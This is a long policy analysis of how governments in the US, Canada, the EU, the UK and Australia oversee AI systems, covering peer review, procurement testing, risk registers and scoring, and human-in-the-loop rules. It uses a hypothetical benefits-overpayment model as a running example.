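Canadian departments must get an outside review of any system at impact level II or above. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at levels II and III, and at least two experts and two independent reports at level IV. The benefits model would need a review whether it scored just above or just below the line between levels II and III.

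Reviewers can come from government, universities, civil society or private firms, and should normally have at least five years of relevant experience. The guide recommends people from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include payment for the review. The department should allow enough time, for example one to three months.

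The reviewer first checks the department's answers to the impact questionnaire against the evidence. If any discrepancies would require an update, the review should stop until the department has dealt with them. This helps guard against the scoring problem in the Canadian system, where one doubtful mitigation point can move a model down a level. The reviewer then examines matters such as data quality, fairness, security and the choice of model, with access to the model itself where possible. The guide doesn't require reviewers to reproduce the system's outputs in every case, so even an expert may have to rely on the department's test results.

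The department writes a response to the report, and both documents go to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme before launch. Canadian reviewers have no veto either, so the department can decline a recommendation, but it should give its reasons. It must publish the review before the system goes into production. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, it can publish a plain-language summary instead and justify the choice. The government encourages but does not require departments to publish their responses.

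| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | Someone in the agency who was not involved in development | None required by Article 27 | One or more experts from level II up, preferably from outside the department |
| Who receives the result | The official who accepts the risk; OMB can request reports on compliance | The market surveillance authority | The responsible assistant deputy minister |
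| Publication | Not required by M-25-21 | Not required by Article 27 | Full review or summary before launch |

Publication became part of the Canadian rules over time. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended that departments finish the review before deployment and publish at least a summary. The secretariat's later *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that departments send it a signed summary of how each system complies before launch. The stated goal was to increase and verify compliance, which suggests that the secretariat did not think publication was enough.

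Publishing completed impact assessments at least lets outsiders judge their quality. During consultations for the third review, some participants told the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat that completed assessments should be better and easier to find. Their comments do not show how many assessments were poor or what was wrong with them. American assessments are harder for outsiders to judge because agencies do not have to publish them.

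### What agencies' contracts let them test

An agency that buys its AI can carry out these checks only if it has the expertise and its contract gives it access. GAO examined 13 acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed officials, including some at the Department of Commerce. They chose the cases for variety, so the results do not show how common each problem is. The contracts also predate the April 2025 memoranda, so the review cannot show whether OMB's rules solve the problems it describes.

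Officials at all five agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, said that well-defined universal tests do not yet exist because AI services vary so much. A Veterans Affairs team buying software to help process benefits claims also struggled to write criteria for choosing between vendors because it had too few technical specialists.

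Some teams found ways to test early. Maven, a military programme that analyses images to identify potential targets, awarded small contracts to several vendors and tried their products before committing further. It took this approach after its early contracts, which lacked clear requirements, left officials unable to hold vendors to account. GSA repeatedly runs competing language models through the same tests, partly to find out whether a new version justifies its higher price. Repeating the tests also shows whether a model has got worse since the agency first approved it.

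FEMA bought a generative AI tool to help local communities plan for natural disasters. To meet its deadlines, the agency used an existing contract instead of negotiating a new one, under which it could not require the vendor to do further testing to improve the planning features. Using an existing contract is faster, but an agency may not discover that it lacks a testing clause until it needs the vendor's help.

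Data rights caused similar trouble at FEMA, which could not share the outputs of its damage model with other federal and state partners because it had not obtained certain rights when it awarded the contract. Officials on some of the more established programmes told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over owning algorithms. This seems right for testing, because an agency that controls its own claims records and their correct outcomes can run the same cases through a rival product, even if it never sees either vendor's code.

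GAO's main criticism was that agencies did not pass on what they had learned. Under M-25-22, agencies should share knowledge about AI purchases through an online repository that GSA develops, but none of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined systematically collected lessons to put in it. Officials said their departments' policies did not require it. FEMA did not document the weaknesses its staff had found in the damage model, and GAO found that FEMA had kept the vendor on for another 12 months. Homeland Security later told GAO that FEMA had retired the model. Veterans Affairs kept no record of the lessons from SoKAT, although it has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

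GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect lessons, including lessons about contract clauses, and submit them to the repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

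## What reaches the board: risk registers, risk appetite and sign-off

The leaders of a large agency cannot read every impact assessment, so they depend on shorter documents that their staff prepare. The people who make the strategic decisions about funding, scope and procurement are also typically not specialists, according to the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), which the UK's public spending watchdog wrote for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies.

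### Four documents and the decisions they support

A risk register lists each risk with its likelihood, impact, owner and treatment. Leaders use it to decide which risks need more money, staff or attention. A risk appetite statement gives officials a limit for judging a particular risk. A summary of high-impact uses shows leaders how many sensitive systems the agency runs and where, which helps them decide whether the agency is taking on too much at once. A signed risk acceptance records which official chose to go ahead and what information the decision was based on.

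In the benefits example, the appetite statement might cap the share of repayment letters that go to people who owe nothing. The register would show how close the model is to the cap. The summary might show that the same vendor supplies two other models that decide on benefits, and the signed acceptance would name the official who approved the launch.

"Board" can mean several things in government. A British departmental board has executive and non-executive members and covers all the department's work. American agencies have AI boards made up of their own officials. In Australia, a single senior executive can replace a board for a high-risk use. A general board can weigh an AI project against other spending but may have little time for it. A dedicated AI board has more time and expertise but may come to see adopting AI as its job.

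### The American board and delegated acceptance

The Office of Management and Budget requires large American agencies to convene an AI governance board, though an existing committee can serve as the board. The chair is an official at Deputy Secretary level, usually the second-highest post in a department, and the vice-chair is the Chief AI Officer. The board must include people from the offices responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal advice, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Where relevant, agencies must add officials from management, personnel, procurement, customer experience, programme evaluation and the programmes that use AI.

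This range of members makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem. For the benefits model, a statistician might ask what share of its flags are correct, a civil rights official might ask who is wrongly flagged, and a budget official might ask who will review the thousands of extra claims. But the board's mandate is only to "coordinate and govern issues" related to AI. OMB does not require it to approve individual uses or to see the signed risk acceptances.

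The Chief AI Officer is responsible for setting up the process for identifying high-impact uses, arranging independent review, tracking high-impact uses centrally and advising the head of the agency. In a large agency, the officer must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent. Agencies may give the role to an existing official, such as the Chief Information Officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. This avoids creating another post, but the official may oversee the risks of systems that their own office bought.

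OMB says agency heads should let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risk, partly so that "swift action is possible with sufficient guardrails in place". A board that meets every few months could delay a simple improvement for most of a year if members kept sending it back with questions. It would also have a lot to read, since Veterans Affairs alone reported 90 deployed high-impact uses.

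Delegation also gives the decision to someone who knows the programme. The director of the benefits programme knows how long caseworkers need for a claim and how a wrongful letter affects a claimant on a small income. A director who also answers for the programme's results has a reason to take false alarms seriously.

But that director may also have promised savings from the model, which would be a reason to launch it despite a poor test. The director would not have to show the board the independent reviewer's warnings. The Chief AI Officer would know about the use but might not know how much risk the director had accepted.

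Individual decisions can also add up to a risk that nobody chose. Suppose ten officials each accept a 10% chance that their system will fail seriously within a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one serious failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten systems rely on the same vendor's model, one fault could make them fail together. Each official's decision might be reasonable on its own, but someone has to see all ten to judge the combined risk.

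The American rules are oddly stricter about skipping a required practice than about accepting a poor test result. Only the Chief AI Officer may waive a required practice, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The benefits agency would therefore need the officer's written approval to skip testing. But if it tested the model, found that only 13.9% of its flags were right and launched it anyway, the programme director's signature could be enough.

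A better arrangement would let the director accept risks within the board's stated appetite and leave anything above it to the board. Canada's 2023 directive similarly required more senior approval at higher impact levels. The arrangement works only if the appetite statement contains limits that an official can measure.

### Who answers for AI in Britain and Australia

British departments manage AI within their general system for managing risk, which the UK Government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk* describes. Departments must follow its main principles or explain why they have not in the governance statement published with their annual accounts. The supporting principles are advisory. One of these is that the board should determine the organisation's principal risks and how much of them it is willing to take.

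A principal risk could seriously affect the organisation's performance or reputation, alone or in combination with other risks. A single AI tool used in one office often won't meet that definition, so the board may hear about it only if staff group it with similar tools. The UK Government also advises boards to agree in advance what should trigger an urgent report to them, since a risk can turn into harm between meetings.

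Each organisation also has an accounting officer. In a central government department, the Treasury appoints the permanent head to this role. Accounting officers are responsible for their organisation's compliance with existing rules and guidance. Every year they sign statements that acknowledge their responsibilities and give assurance that internal controls are adequate, so a department cannot easily blame a committee when its controls fail. But these statements cover the whole organisation's controls, from payroll to building safety, so an accounting officer could sign them in good faith without having heard of the benefits model.

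Some AI never goes through a project that would produce a register entry, so a committee that looks only at the register would miss it. The National Audit Office notes that office software such as Microsoft 365 now includes AI by default, and that other products run it in the background, where users may not notice it. It also warns that pilots can gradually move into live use without proper controls. It suggests that audit and risk committees ask whether the organisation knows about everything it is piloting, and whether someone is accountable for AI embedded in other companies' products.

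Under the *Standard for accountability* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, an accountable official is responsible for an agency's implementation of the AI policy, and an accountable use case owner is responsible for assessing and monitoring a particular use. The accountable official can be one person or the chair of a body, and agencies can split either role. Splitting ownership of the benefits model between the programme and the technology division would bring in people who understand claims and people who understand software, but after a failure each side could say the other should have caught it.

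Australian agencies must send their internal registers to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. Each entry includes the owner's name, the inherent risk rating (before safeguards) and the residual risk rating (after safeguards). Entries don't have to list the safeguards themselves, so a reader could see a rating fall from high to medium without learning why. Agencies also notify the Digital Transformation Agency separately of high-risk uses, but this notice is not meant to stop deployment.

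Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Human-centred values* guidance, officials use the impact assessment to list each medium or high risk, summarise the safeguards and explain how these changed the residual rating. Agencies still need a full risk management plan, which the Digital Transformation Agency says the assessment does not replace. An executive who wants to know whether the benefits model is safe may therefore need three documents.

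### The UK toolkit

The UK Government's AI Risk Management Toolkit applies the Orange Book's risk management process to AI. Section D of the Orange Book divides this process into identifying and assessing risks, treating them, monitoring them and reporting on them. The toolkit consists of an assessment guide, a set of critical questions, a workbook and a monitoring dashboard. Teams may use an existing risk register instead of the workbook if the register contains enough information to track the risks, safeguards and owners.

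A team with varied expertise, ideally led by an AI governance officer, starts with the critical questions, which cover nine kinds of risk: financial, legal, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress, technical robustness, security, and harm to people or the environment. For instance, the team considers whether the people responsible for an AI system have the authority to get the information they need, and whether a human reviewer has the expertise and information to do the job. A team can answer "yes" to both without much evidence, so the questions are most useful when someone outside the project checks the answers.

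The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and the workbook multiplies the two scores. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, 3 means 20% to 50%, 4 means 50% to 80%, and 5 means above 80%. Impact runs from negligible to catastrophic, with bands for measurable harms such as financial loss, downtime, complaints and costs to citizens.

Before choosing a treatment, the team compares the risk with the department's risk appetite. The toolkit has sample wording for five levels of appetite: averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. A department with an "averse" position on fairness would have no appetite for any AI project that may affect people's rights, which would rule out the benefits model. An "open" department could accept the model if the benefits outweighed the risks and it had appropriate controls.

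The UK Government warns that teams will struggle without "clearly defined and measurable" levels of risk appetite, but its own sample definitions are hard to measure. On fairness, "minimal" allows projects with a "low chance" of harming people's rights, and "cautious" allows those with "little chance" of a significant impact. The sample definitions for harm to people and the environment also seem to be in the wrong order. An "averse" department rejects projects with a "high chance" of harm, while a "minimal" one accepts only those with a low chance. Read literally, the averse department could accept a medium chance of harm that the minimal one would refuse.

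Departments are supposed to adapt these samples, and the benefits agency could add a numerical limit. Its board might state that it is cautious about wrongful repayment demands and that no more than 5% of letters in any month may go to people who owe nothing. Project teams can also set their own limits. The Government Security Group's *Working out the project’s security risk appetite* advises teams to write a statement of acceptable cyber risk while they are still gathering requirements, early enough to change the design.

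The team can then avoid the risk, limit it, transfer some of it to a third party or accept it. One suggested way to transfer the risk of poor accuracy is to tell users that they must verify the outputs and rely on them at their own risk. In the benefits agency, this would make caseworkers responsible for the model's mistakes without giving them more time to find them, and the claimant would still receive the same wrongful letter.

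The UK Government encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the digital service and the technology department. Sharing could reveal a fault that several departments have each recorded as minor, but it is voluntary. The toolkit is also too new to have a track record.

### A register entry for the benefits model

Suppose the agency has caseworkers open every flagged claim and approve a letter only if the original records show an overpayment. If they approve letters for all 800 real overpayments and for 0.5% of the model's 4,950 monthly false alarms, they approve about 825 letters a month, of which about 25, or 3%, are wrong.

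The table compares a full entry for this risk with a weak one. The details are hypothetical, and the likelihood and impact scores use the UK toolkit's scales.

| Field | Measurable entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | In at least one month of the next 12, more than 5% of approved repayment letters are for people who owe nothing | The model may be inaccurate |
| Owner | The director of the benefits programme, by name | AI team |
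| Likelihood | 3 (20% to 50%), from a three-month pilot; limited evidence | 2 |
| Impact | 4: about 42 wrongful demands in the month, averaging £600 each, or £25,200 | 3 |
| Score | 12 | 6 |
| Control | A caseworker checks the original records before approving a letter and can reject any flag | Human review |
| Evidence that the control works | Each month, a separate team rechecks 200 random letters before posting, without seeing the model's score; it found 5, 7 and 6 wrong in the pilot | Caseworkers have completed training |
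| Early warning | The median time spent on a flagged claim falls below 10 minutes | None |
| Threshold for escalation | 10 or more wrong letters in the sample: the owner stops all letters that day and tells the Chief AI Officer. Twice in six months: the board decides whether to keep the model | If issues arise |
| Acceptance | Signed and dated by the owner; expires after 12 months | Approved |

The measurable entry includes most of what the UK Government recommends recording about a risk treatment, such as who is responsible, how the organisation will measure performance and what would give early warning. Maintaining it means rechecking 200 letters a month, which takes about 67 hours at 20 minutes a letter. The agency should include those hours when it compares the model with its existing process.

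The threshold would sometimes make the agency stop its letters unnecessarily. If 3% of all letters were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain ten or more wrong ones by chance in about one month in 20. If the true share rose to 8%, the sample would reach the threshold in nearly every month. A larger sample would reduce false alarms about the caseworkers' work but take more hours to check.

In the weak entry, "human review" could describe caseworkers who reject every false alarm and send no wrongful letters, or caseworkers who approve every flag and send 4,950 wrongful letters a month. The entry would be the same in both cases, and it would look reassuring because its score is half that of the measurable entry. FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* similarly argues that a reviewer may meet the formal requirement but lack the information, expertise,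 time or support to challenge the system. It argues that someone must also have the power to suspend the system, which the measurable entry gives to the owner.

Training is useful, but a board cannot tell from completion records whether caseworkers catch mistakes. A board member who sees only the weak entry should ask how many flags caseworkers rejected last month and how many of their approvals a second person found wrong. If nobody knows, the agency has no basis for the lower score.

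### Problems with likelihood-times-impact scores

Scores let leaders quickly sort a long list of risks. The UK Government rightly argues that an organisation cannot compare or combine risks without a common standard, and even a rough score is more useful than an unranked list. But the numbers on these scales are labels for ranges. An impact of 4 is not twice an impact of 2, so multiplying the labels can give misleading results.

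Multiplying likelihood by impact can give very different risks the same score. On the toolkit's financial scale, a near-certain loss of less than £10,000 (likelihood 5, impact 1) can score the same as a 4% chance of losing £50 million (likelihood 1, impact 5), which is an expected loss of £2 million.

Scores can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 60% chance of losing £60,000 has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, for a score of 12. A 15% chance of losing £10 million has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5, for a score of 10. The second risk has an expected loss of £1.5 million, about 42 times the first one's £36,000, but a board that took risks in order of score would discuss it later.

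The top financial band starts at £1 million and has no upper limit, so for a department that pays out billions, an embarrassing error and a national scandal would both score 5. Training costs above £100,000 also count as catastrophic, so teaching a large workforce to use a new tool could get the same impact score as a major failure of the tool. Departments with large budgets would need to set their own bands.

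A risk score can depend on the period over which financial costs are counted, but the toolkit's table of impacts does not specify a period, and the score does not show which one was used. The benefits agency's 42 wrongful demands cost claimants £25,200 in one month, which gives an impact of 4. If the problem continued at that rate for a year, the cost would be £302,400 and the impact would be 5, raising the score from 12 to 15.

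The toolkit's guidance also lets teams choose how to combine several impacts, either by taking a weighted average or by using the highest. If a fault would barely affect the agency but cause catastrophic harm to claimants, the impacts might be 1 and 5. With a likelihood of 3, equal weights give an impact of 3 and a score of 9, while using the higher impact gives a score of 15. The higher score is more suitable for decisions about people's benefits, because averaging lets the low impact on the agency offset the harm to claimants.

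Likelihood is often the least reliable number in a risk register. The UK Government acknowledges that new AI projects lack historical data, and sensibly suggests combining expert judgment with model tests, user research and whatever records exist. But in a register, a 2 that an expert guessed looks the same as a 2 based on a year of monitoring. Near the edge of a likelihood band, a small change in the guess can also change the score sharply. Moving from 19% to 21% raises the score of a catastrophic risk from 10 to 15. Giving a likelihood range and its source alongside the score would show how uncertain the estimate is.

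Rare disasters are especially easy to overlook. Australia's first AI policy, which took effect in September 2024, had a matrix for identifying high-risk uses. According to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*, the high-risk range ran from moderate consequences that were almost certain to severe consequences that were "unlikely but not rare". A system with a very small chance of cutting off thousands of people's payments could therefore have fallen outside it. An agency can guard against this by sending every risk with a catastrophic impact to the board, however unlikely it seems to the team that scored it.

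## In the loop and on the loop: what the rules say

When an agency writes "human review" in its risk register, it may mean that a caseworker reads every file or that a manager glances at a monthly chart. Three common labels distinguish these arrangements.

A human *in the loop* approves each case, so a repayment letter would go out only after a caseworker had opened the flagged claim and agreed. A human *on the loop* monitors a system that acts by itself, so the letters would go out automatically unless an official watching the figures held back a batch. A human *in command* has authority over the whole system, including what the agency uses it for and whether to use it at all. The programme director might limit the model to large overpayments, or withdraw it.

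*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command, citing European Union guidance from 2019 for each. It recommends a person in the loop for medium- and high-risk systems and a person on the loop for low-risk ones. But its examples show how easily the labels can be confused. The human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, and the human in the loop is a researcher who checks which patients an AI system has selected for a trial. Both researchers are reviewing outputs, and neither example depends on authority over the system as a whole.

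### The military version

The distinction between approving and monitoring was part of American weapons policy before the European guidance appeared. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) set rules for weapons that can find or attack targets with some independence. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts these weapons mainly by who selects the target:

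- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but its operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

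The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds the loop labels, which none of these definitions mentions. It equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop, and full autonomy with a human out of the loop. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the directive's definitions have spread into mainstream debates.

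The directive defines the operator's role more exactly than the labels do. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, but the operator must still choose what to attack. The operator may choose a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole model of tank. Otherwise an operator could select every tank of one model and leave the weapon to find them.

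The same distinction is useful in a benefits office. An official who approves repayment letters as a group, for all claims with a risk score above 0.9, has not decided any individual claim. By analogy with the weapons directive, that official is out of the loop, even if the agency's records show an approval for each letter.

However, a person in the loop may make only one decision, well before any harm, and have no control after that. The directive counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because the operator picks the target before launch. The missile then homes in by itself, and the operator may have no way to call it back.

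Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military can use them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the review if they attack only equipment, not people. This is probably because a crew facing dozens of incoming missiles cannot approve each interception in time.

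This exemption is hard to reconcile with Kandikatla and Radeljić's suggestion to keep humans on the loop only for low-risk systems. Missile defence is extremely dangerous, but waiting for approval may be more dangerous. The choice between approval and monitoring therefore depends on the harm a delay would do as well as the harm a mistake would do. The directive exempts these weapons only for a narrow defensive task and a narrow class of target.

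### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's central requirement is that the people who command and operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The 2012 version used nearly the same words, and the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, pointed out that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained.

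The US government defended the vagueness in a 2018 white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes. The government argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon, type of warfare or function within a weapon. It also said that human judgment over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon, and can consist of decisions about when, where, how and why to use it. This is a reasonable case against applying one rule to both missile defences and armed drones, but it leaves an inspector no way to establish that a particular weapon involved too little human judgment.

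Other parts of the directive are easier to check because an inspector can test them in an exercise, even without an exact definition of "appropriate". The controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The armed services must also certify that operators have had suitable training.

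These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June, or by 3 September, and to review it every year. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern about a rapid update and asked what the department would do to reduce the risks if the revision limited human judgment over the use of force. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language article that relays Washington Post reporting.

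The revision could follow the memorandum, which requires military and intelligence AI to be "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A commander could arguably meet that definition by reviewing each day's strikes and adjusting the software before the next, without approving any targets. The memorandum doesn't rule out approval, and it keeps commanders accountable, but its definition is closer to having a human on the loop than in it.

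According to RTVI, American and Russian diplomats also had a provision removed from a draft United Nations text on such weapons. The provision would have required a person to verify targets chosen by AI before a strike. The draft is only advisory, though it could lead to a binding treaty.

### The American civilian clause

For civilian agencies, the Office of Management and Budget covers human oversight in two sentences of M-25-21. The first requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". It doesn't specify whether a person must approve each case or monitor the system, so an agency could defend either arrangement as suitable.

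The second sentence requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The reference to existing practices weakens the duty considerably, because an agency that has always sent its letters in one overnight batch, with no means of holding them back, could argue that a hold would be inconsistent with its practices. An agency usually needs a fail-safe most when it automates a process that people used to slow down, so existing practice is a poor reason to leave one out.

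Footnote 31 to the clause covers safety mechanisms that must act at once to prevent harm. The Office of Management and Budget accepts that having a person approve their activation would not be practicable. If software detects a gas leak in a federal building and shuts the valve, waiting for a manager's approval would let the gas keep leaking. The agency must still decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate. It could, for instance, test the valve regularly, have an engineer review every activation and name the person who answers for a false alarm.

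The footnote makes sense for the valve because a wrongful shutdown does little harm compared with an explosion, and an engineer can reverse it. But the wording is not limited to physical danger, so a benefits agency might claim that its model prevents financial harm by freezing suspicious payments immediately. A freeze can be urgent if criminals are emptying an account, but a claimant whose payment stops by mistake may be unable to buy food or pay rent. A repayment letter is a much easier case. The overpayment has already happened, so waiting a week for a caseworker to read the file does the agency almost no harm.

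The other minimum practices involve people at different times. Operators must have regular training on the specific system so they can interpret and act on its output. Periodic human reviews cover the system's overall performance, and appeals come only after a decision. An agency could follow all three without anyone looking at a claim before the repayment letter goes out.

Individual departments can add stricter rules. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised Department of Homeland Security directive that still forbids staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits. This rules out a system that denies a benefit by itself. But an officer who glances at the file could claim that the AI output was not the sole basis for the decision, even if the file had little effect on it.

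The same revision narrowed the department's general duty of oversight. The earlier version required human oversight for AI that affected safety or rights and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new version requires it only for high-impact AI, so a use can lose mandatory human oversight and the other safeguards if officials decide that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision. The department's Chief AI Officer can also waive the directive's own requirements, including its prohibitions, within the limits of the law and government-wide policy.

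### Europe, Canada and Britain

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more with what the overseer is able to do. Its stated aim, which Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Providers must design each high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

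This list is much more useful to a buyer than the word "suitable". Before signing a contract, the benefits agency could ask the vendor to show how a caseworker overrides a flag, and whether the override stops the letter or only adds a note to the file. But most of Article 14 concerns what overseers must be able to do, and a caseworker who can reject a flag may never do so. The Act separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most high-risk systems, Article 14 leaves open whether those people examine each case, a sample of cases or only the overall figures.

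Canada's 2023 directive is clearer about when a human must act, because it requires a human to make the final decision at impact levels III and IV, so an agency can't comply at level III just by having someone watch a dashboard. But the final-decision rule doesn't set a minimum for what the officer must read first. An officer who clicks "approve" on a screen that shows only a recommendation has formally made the decision.

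Britain's AI Playbook tells civil servants to have "meaningful human control" at the right stages. This allows for systems such as chatbots, where an official can't check every answer before a member of the public sees it. "Meaningful" implies that a token approval isn't enough. But the Playbook is guidance, and it leaves each team to decide which stages are right and how much control is meaningful. Data protection law has separate rules for solely automated decisions, so teams can't rely on the Playbook alone.

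### Five questions for an oversight rule

To judge how much control a person has over an AI system, an auditor needs to know who oversees it, when they can act, what they can see, what they can change and how long they have. The table compares the main oversight provisions on these points. "Open" means the provision leaves the matter to the agency, although other rules may cover part of it.

| Provision | Who | When | Information | Power | Time |
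|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive | Trained commanders and operators | Target selection, during an engagement or before activation, depending on the weapon | System status; which tasks belong to the operator and which to the system | Select targets, stop an engagement or switch functions off, depending on the weapon | For operator-supervised weapons, enough to prevent unacceptable damage |
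| US memorandum M-25-21 | Open, though operators need training | Open | Training on how to interpret the output | "Intervention", undefined; a fail-safe where practicable | Open |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People whom the deployer assigns | While the system is in use | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | Open |
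| Canada's 2023 directive, levels III and IV | A human | The final decision | Open | Make the decision | Open |
| UK AI Playbook principle | Open | The "right stages" | Open | "Meaningful" control, undefined | Open |

The weapons directive goes furthest on the timing of human intervention. It requires that the operator of an operator-supervised weapon be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive doesn't specify a time in seconds, but engineers can measure how long an operator needs to notice a fault and stop the weapon, then compare that with how quickly the weapon can do harm. If the operator needs eight seconds and the weapon can fire on the wrong target in three, the operator can't prevent the first shot.

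Civilian agencies could use the same comparison. In the benefits office, the harm begins when a claimant receives a wrongful demand. If the system posts letters every night and the official monitoring it sees error figures once a month, the official can't prevent the first month's harm. Holding each batch for a week would give someone time to act without slowing the agency much.

The Canadian rule would prevent the nightly batch at level III, but it would let an officer approve the whole month's letters in an afternoon. Article 14 would require that the officer be able to reject any of them, but that power is of little use without time to find the bad ones. An agency could combine the two provisions by requiring a human decision before the harm occurs, the power to refuse, and enough time and information to use that power.

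### How the labels mislead

A formal label can hide differences in actual control. For example, two hypothetical offices both use the benefits model, which flags 5,750 claims a month, of which only 800 are overpaid.

The first office has a human in the loop, because a caseworker must approve every letter. The screen shows the claimant's name, the amount and a red warning, but not the original records. Managers expect a decision every 30 seconds, so the month's flags take about 48 hours of staff time. If the caseworkers trust the warning and approve everything, 4,950 people receive a wrongful demand.

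In the second office, the letters go out automatically after a week's delay. One official checks a random sample of 200 letters from the first week's queue against the original records, which takes about 67 hours. Around 172 of the 200 would be wrong, so the official would probably stop all the letters well before finishing the sample. The office has only a human on the loop, but nobody receives a wrongful demand.

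Monitoring would work less well with a better model. If only 3% of the letters were wrong, the official would find about six bad ones in a sample of 200 and might reasonably let the rest go out. Someone would have to read each file to protect the claimants affected by the remaining errors. Sampling is a good way to discover that a whole system is failing, and individual review can protect a person from one bad output, so an agency that can afford both has good reason to use both for decisions with serious consequences.

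Speed can also turn approval into a formality in war. Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September. American forces used an AI chatbot to identify almost a thousand targets in the first day of the war with Iran, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by RTVI. A single team checking that many targets one at a time, without a break, would have about a minute and a half for each. Several teams working in parallel would have longer, so the total doesn't prove that the checks were poor, but it does show why a rule that requires a human check also needs to cover staff and time.

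A misleading label can also shift the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat a warning from medical research that a person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures the AI system caused. The caseworker in the first office fits this description. The agency would have a record of the caseworker approving each wrongful letter, but the file would not mention the managers who set the 30-second target and chose what to show on the screen.

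### A clause that an auditor could test

The American oversight clause begins, "Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases." An auditor would struggle to prove that the first office had breached this, because a human there oversees every letter and can intervene, and the managers could say that they consider this suitable.

For the benefits model, the agency could replace the sentence with these five rules:

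1. Before the agency posts a repayment letter, a caseworker who has passed its test on this model decides the claim.
2. The caseworker first opens the original records and notes which entries show an overpayment.
3. The caseworker can reject any flag without a manager's permission.
4. No caseworker receives more than 20 flagged claims a day. Claims above that limit wait, and no letter goes out in the meantime.
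5. If a monthly recheck of 200 approved letters finds 10 or more wrong ones, the programme director stops all letters that day.

An auditor could test the first rule by matching the names on the approvals to the list of people who passed. The auditor could test the second by checking in the software's log whether the caseworker opened the records before approving the letter, and by comparing a sample of the notes with the files.

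The third rule is about power, which is harder to observe, but the number of rejections gives some evidence of it. About 86% of this model's flags are false alarms, so a caseworker who rejects only 5% of flags is either misreading the files or not reading them. The auditor could also ask caseworkers what happens when they reject a flag. If a manager questions every rejection but no approvals, the caseworkers have little power in practice.

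An auditor can check the fourth rule with arithmetic alone. At 20 minutes a claim, 20 claims take six hours and forty minutes, roughly a working day. In a month of 21 working days, one caseworker can decide 420 claims, so the agency needs 14 caseworkers for its 5,750 flags. If it employs five and has no backlog, the auditor can tell without opening a file that it is breaking the limit. To check the fifth rule, the auditor would compare the date of a bad recheck with the dates on the letters that followed.

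Detailed rules have drawbacks too. Fourteen caseworkers may cost more than the model saves, although the agency should learn that before launch. Staff can also open a record without reading it, or write the same note on every claim, so the auditor would still have to check the quality of the decisions as well as the log.

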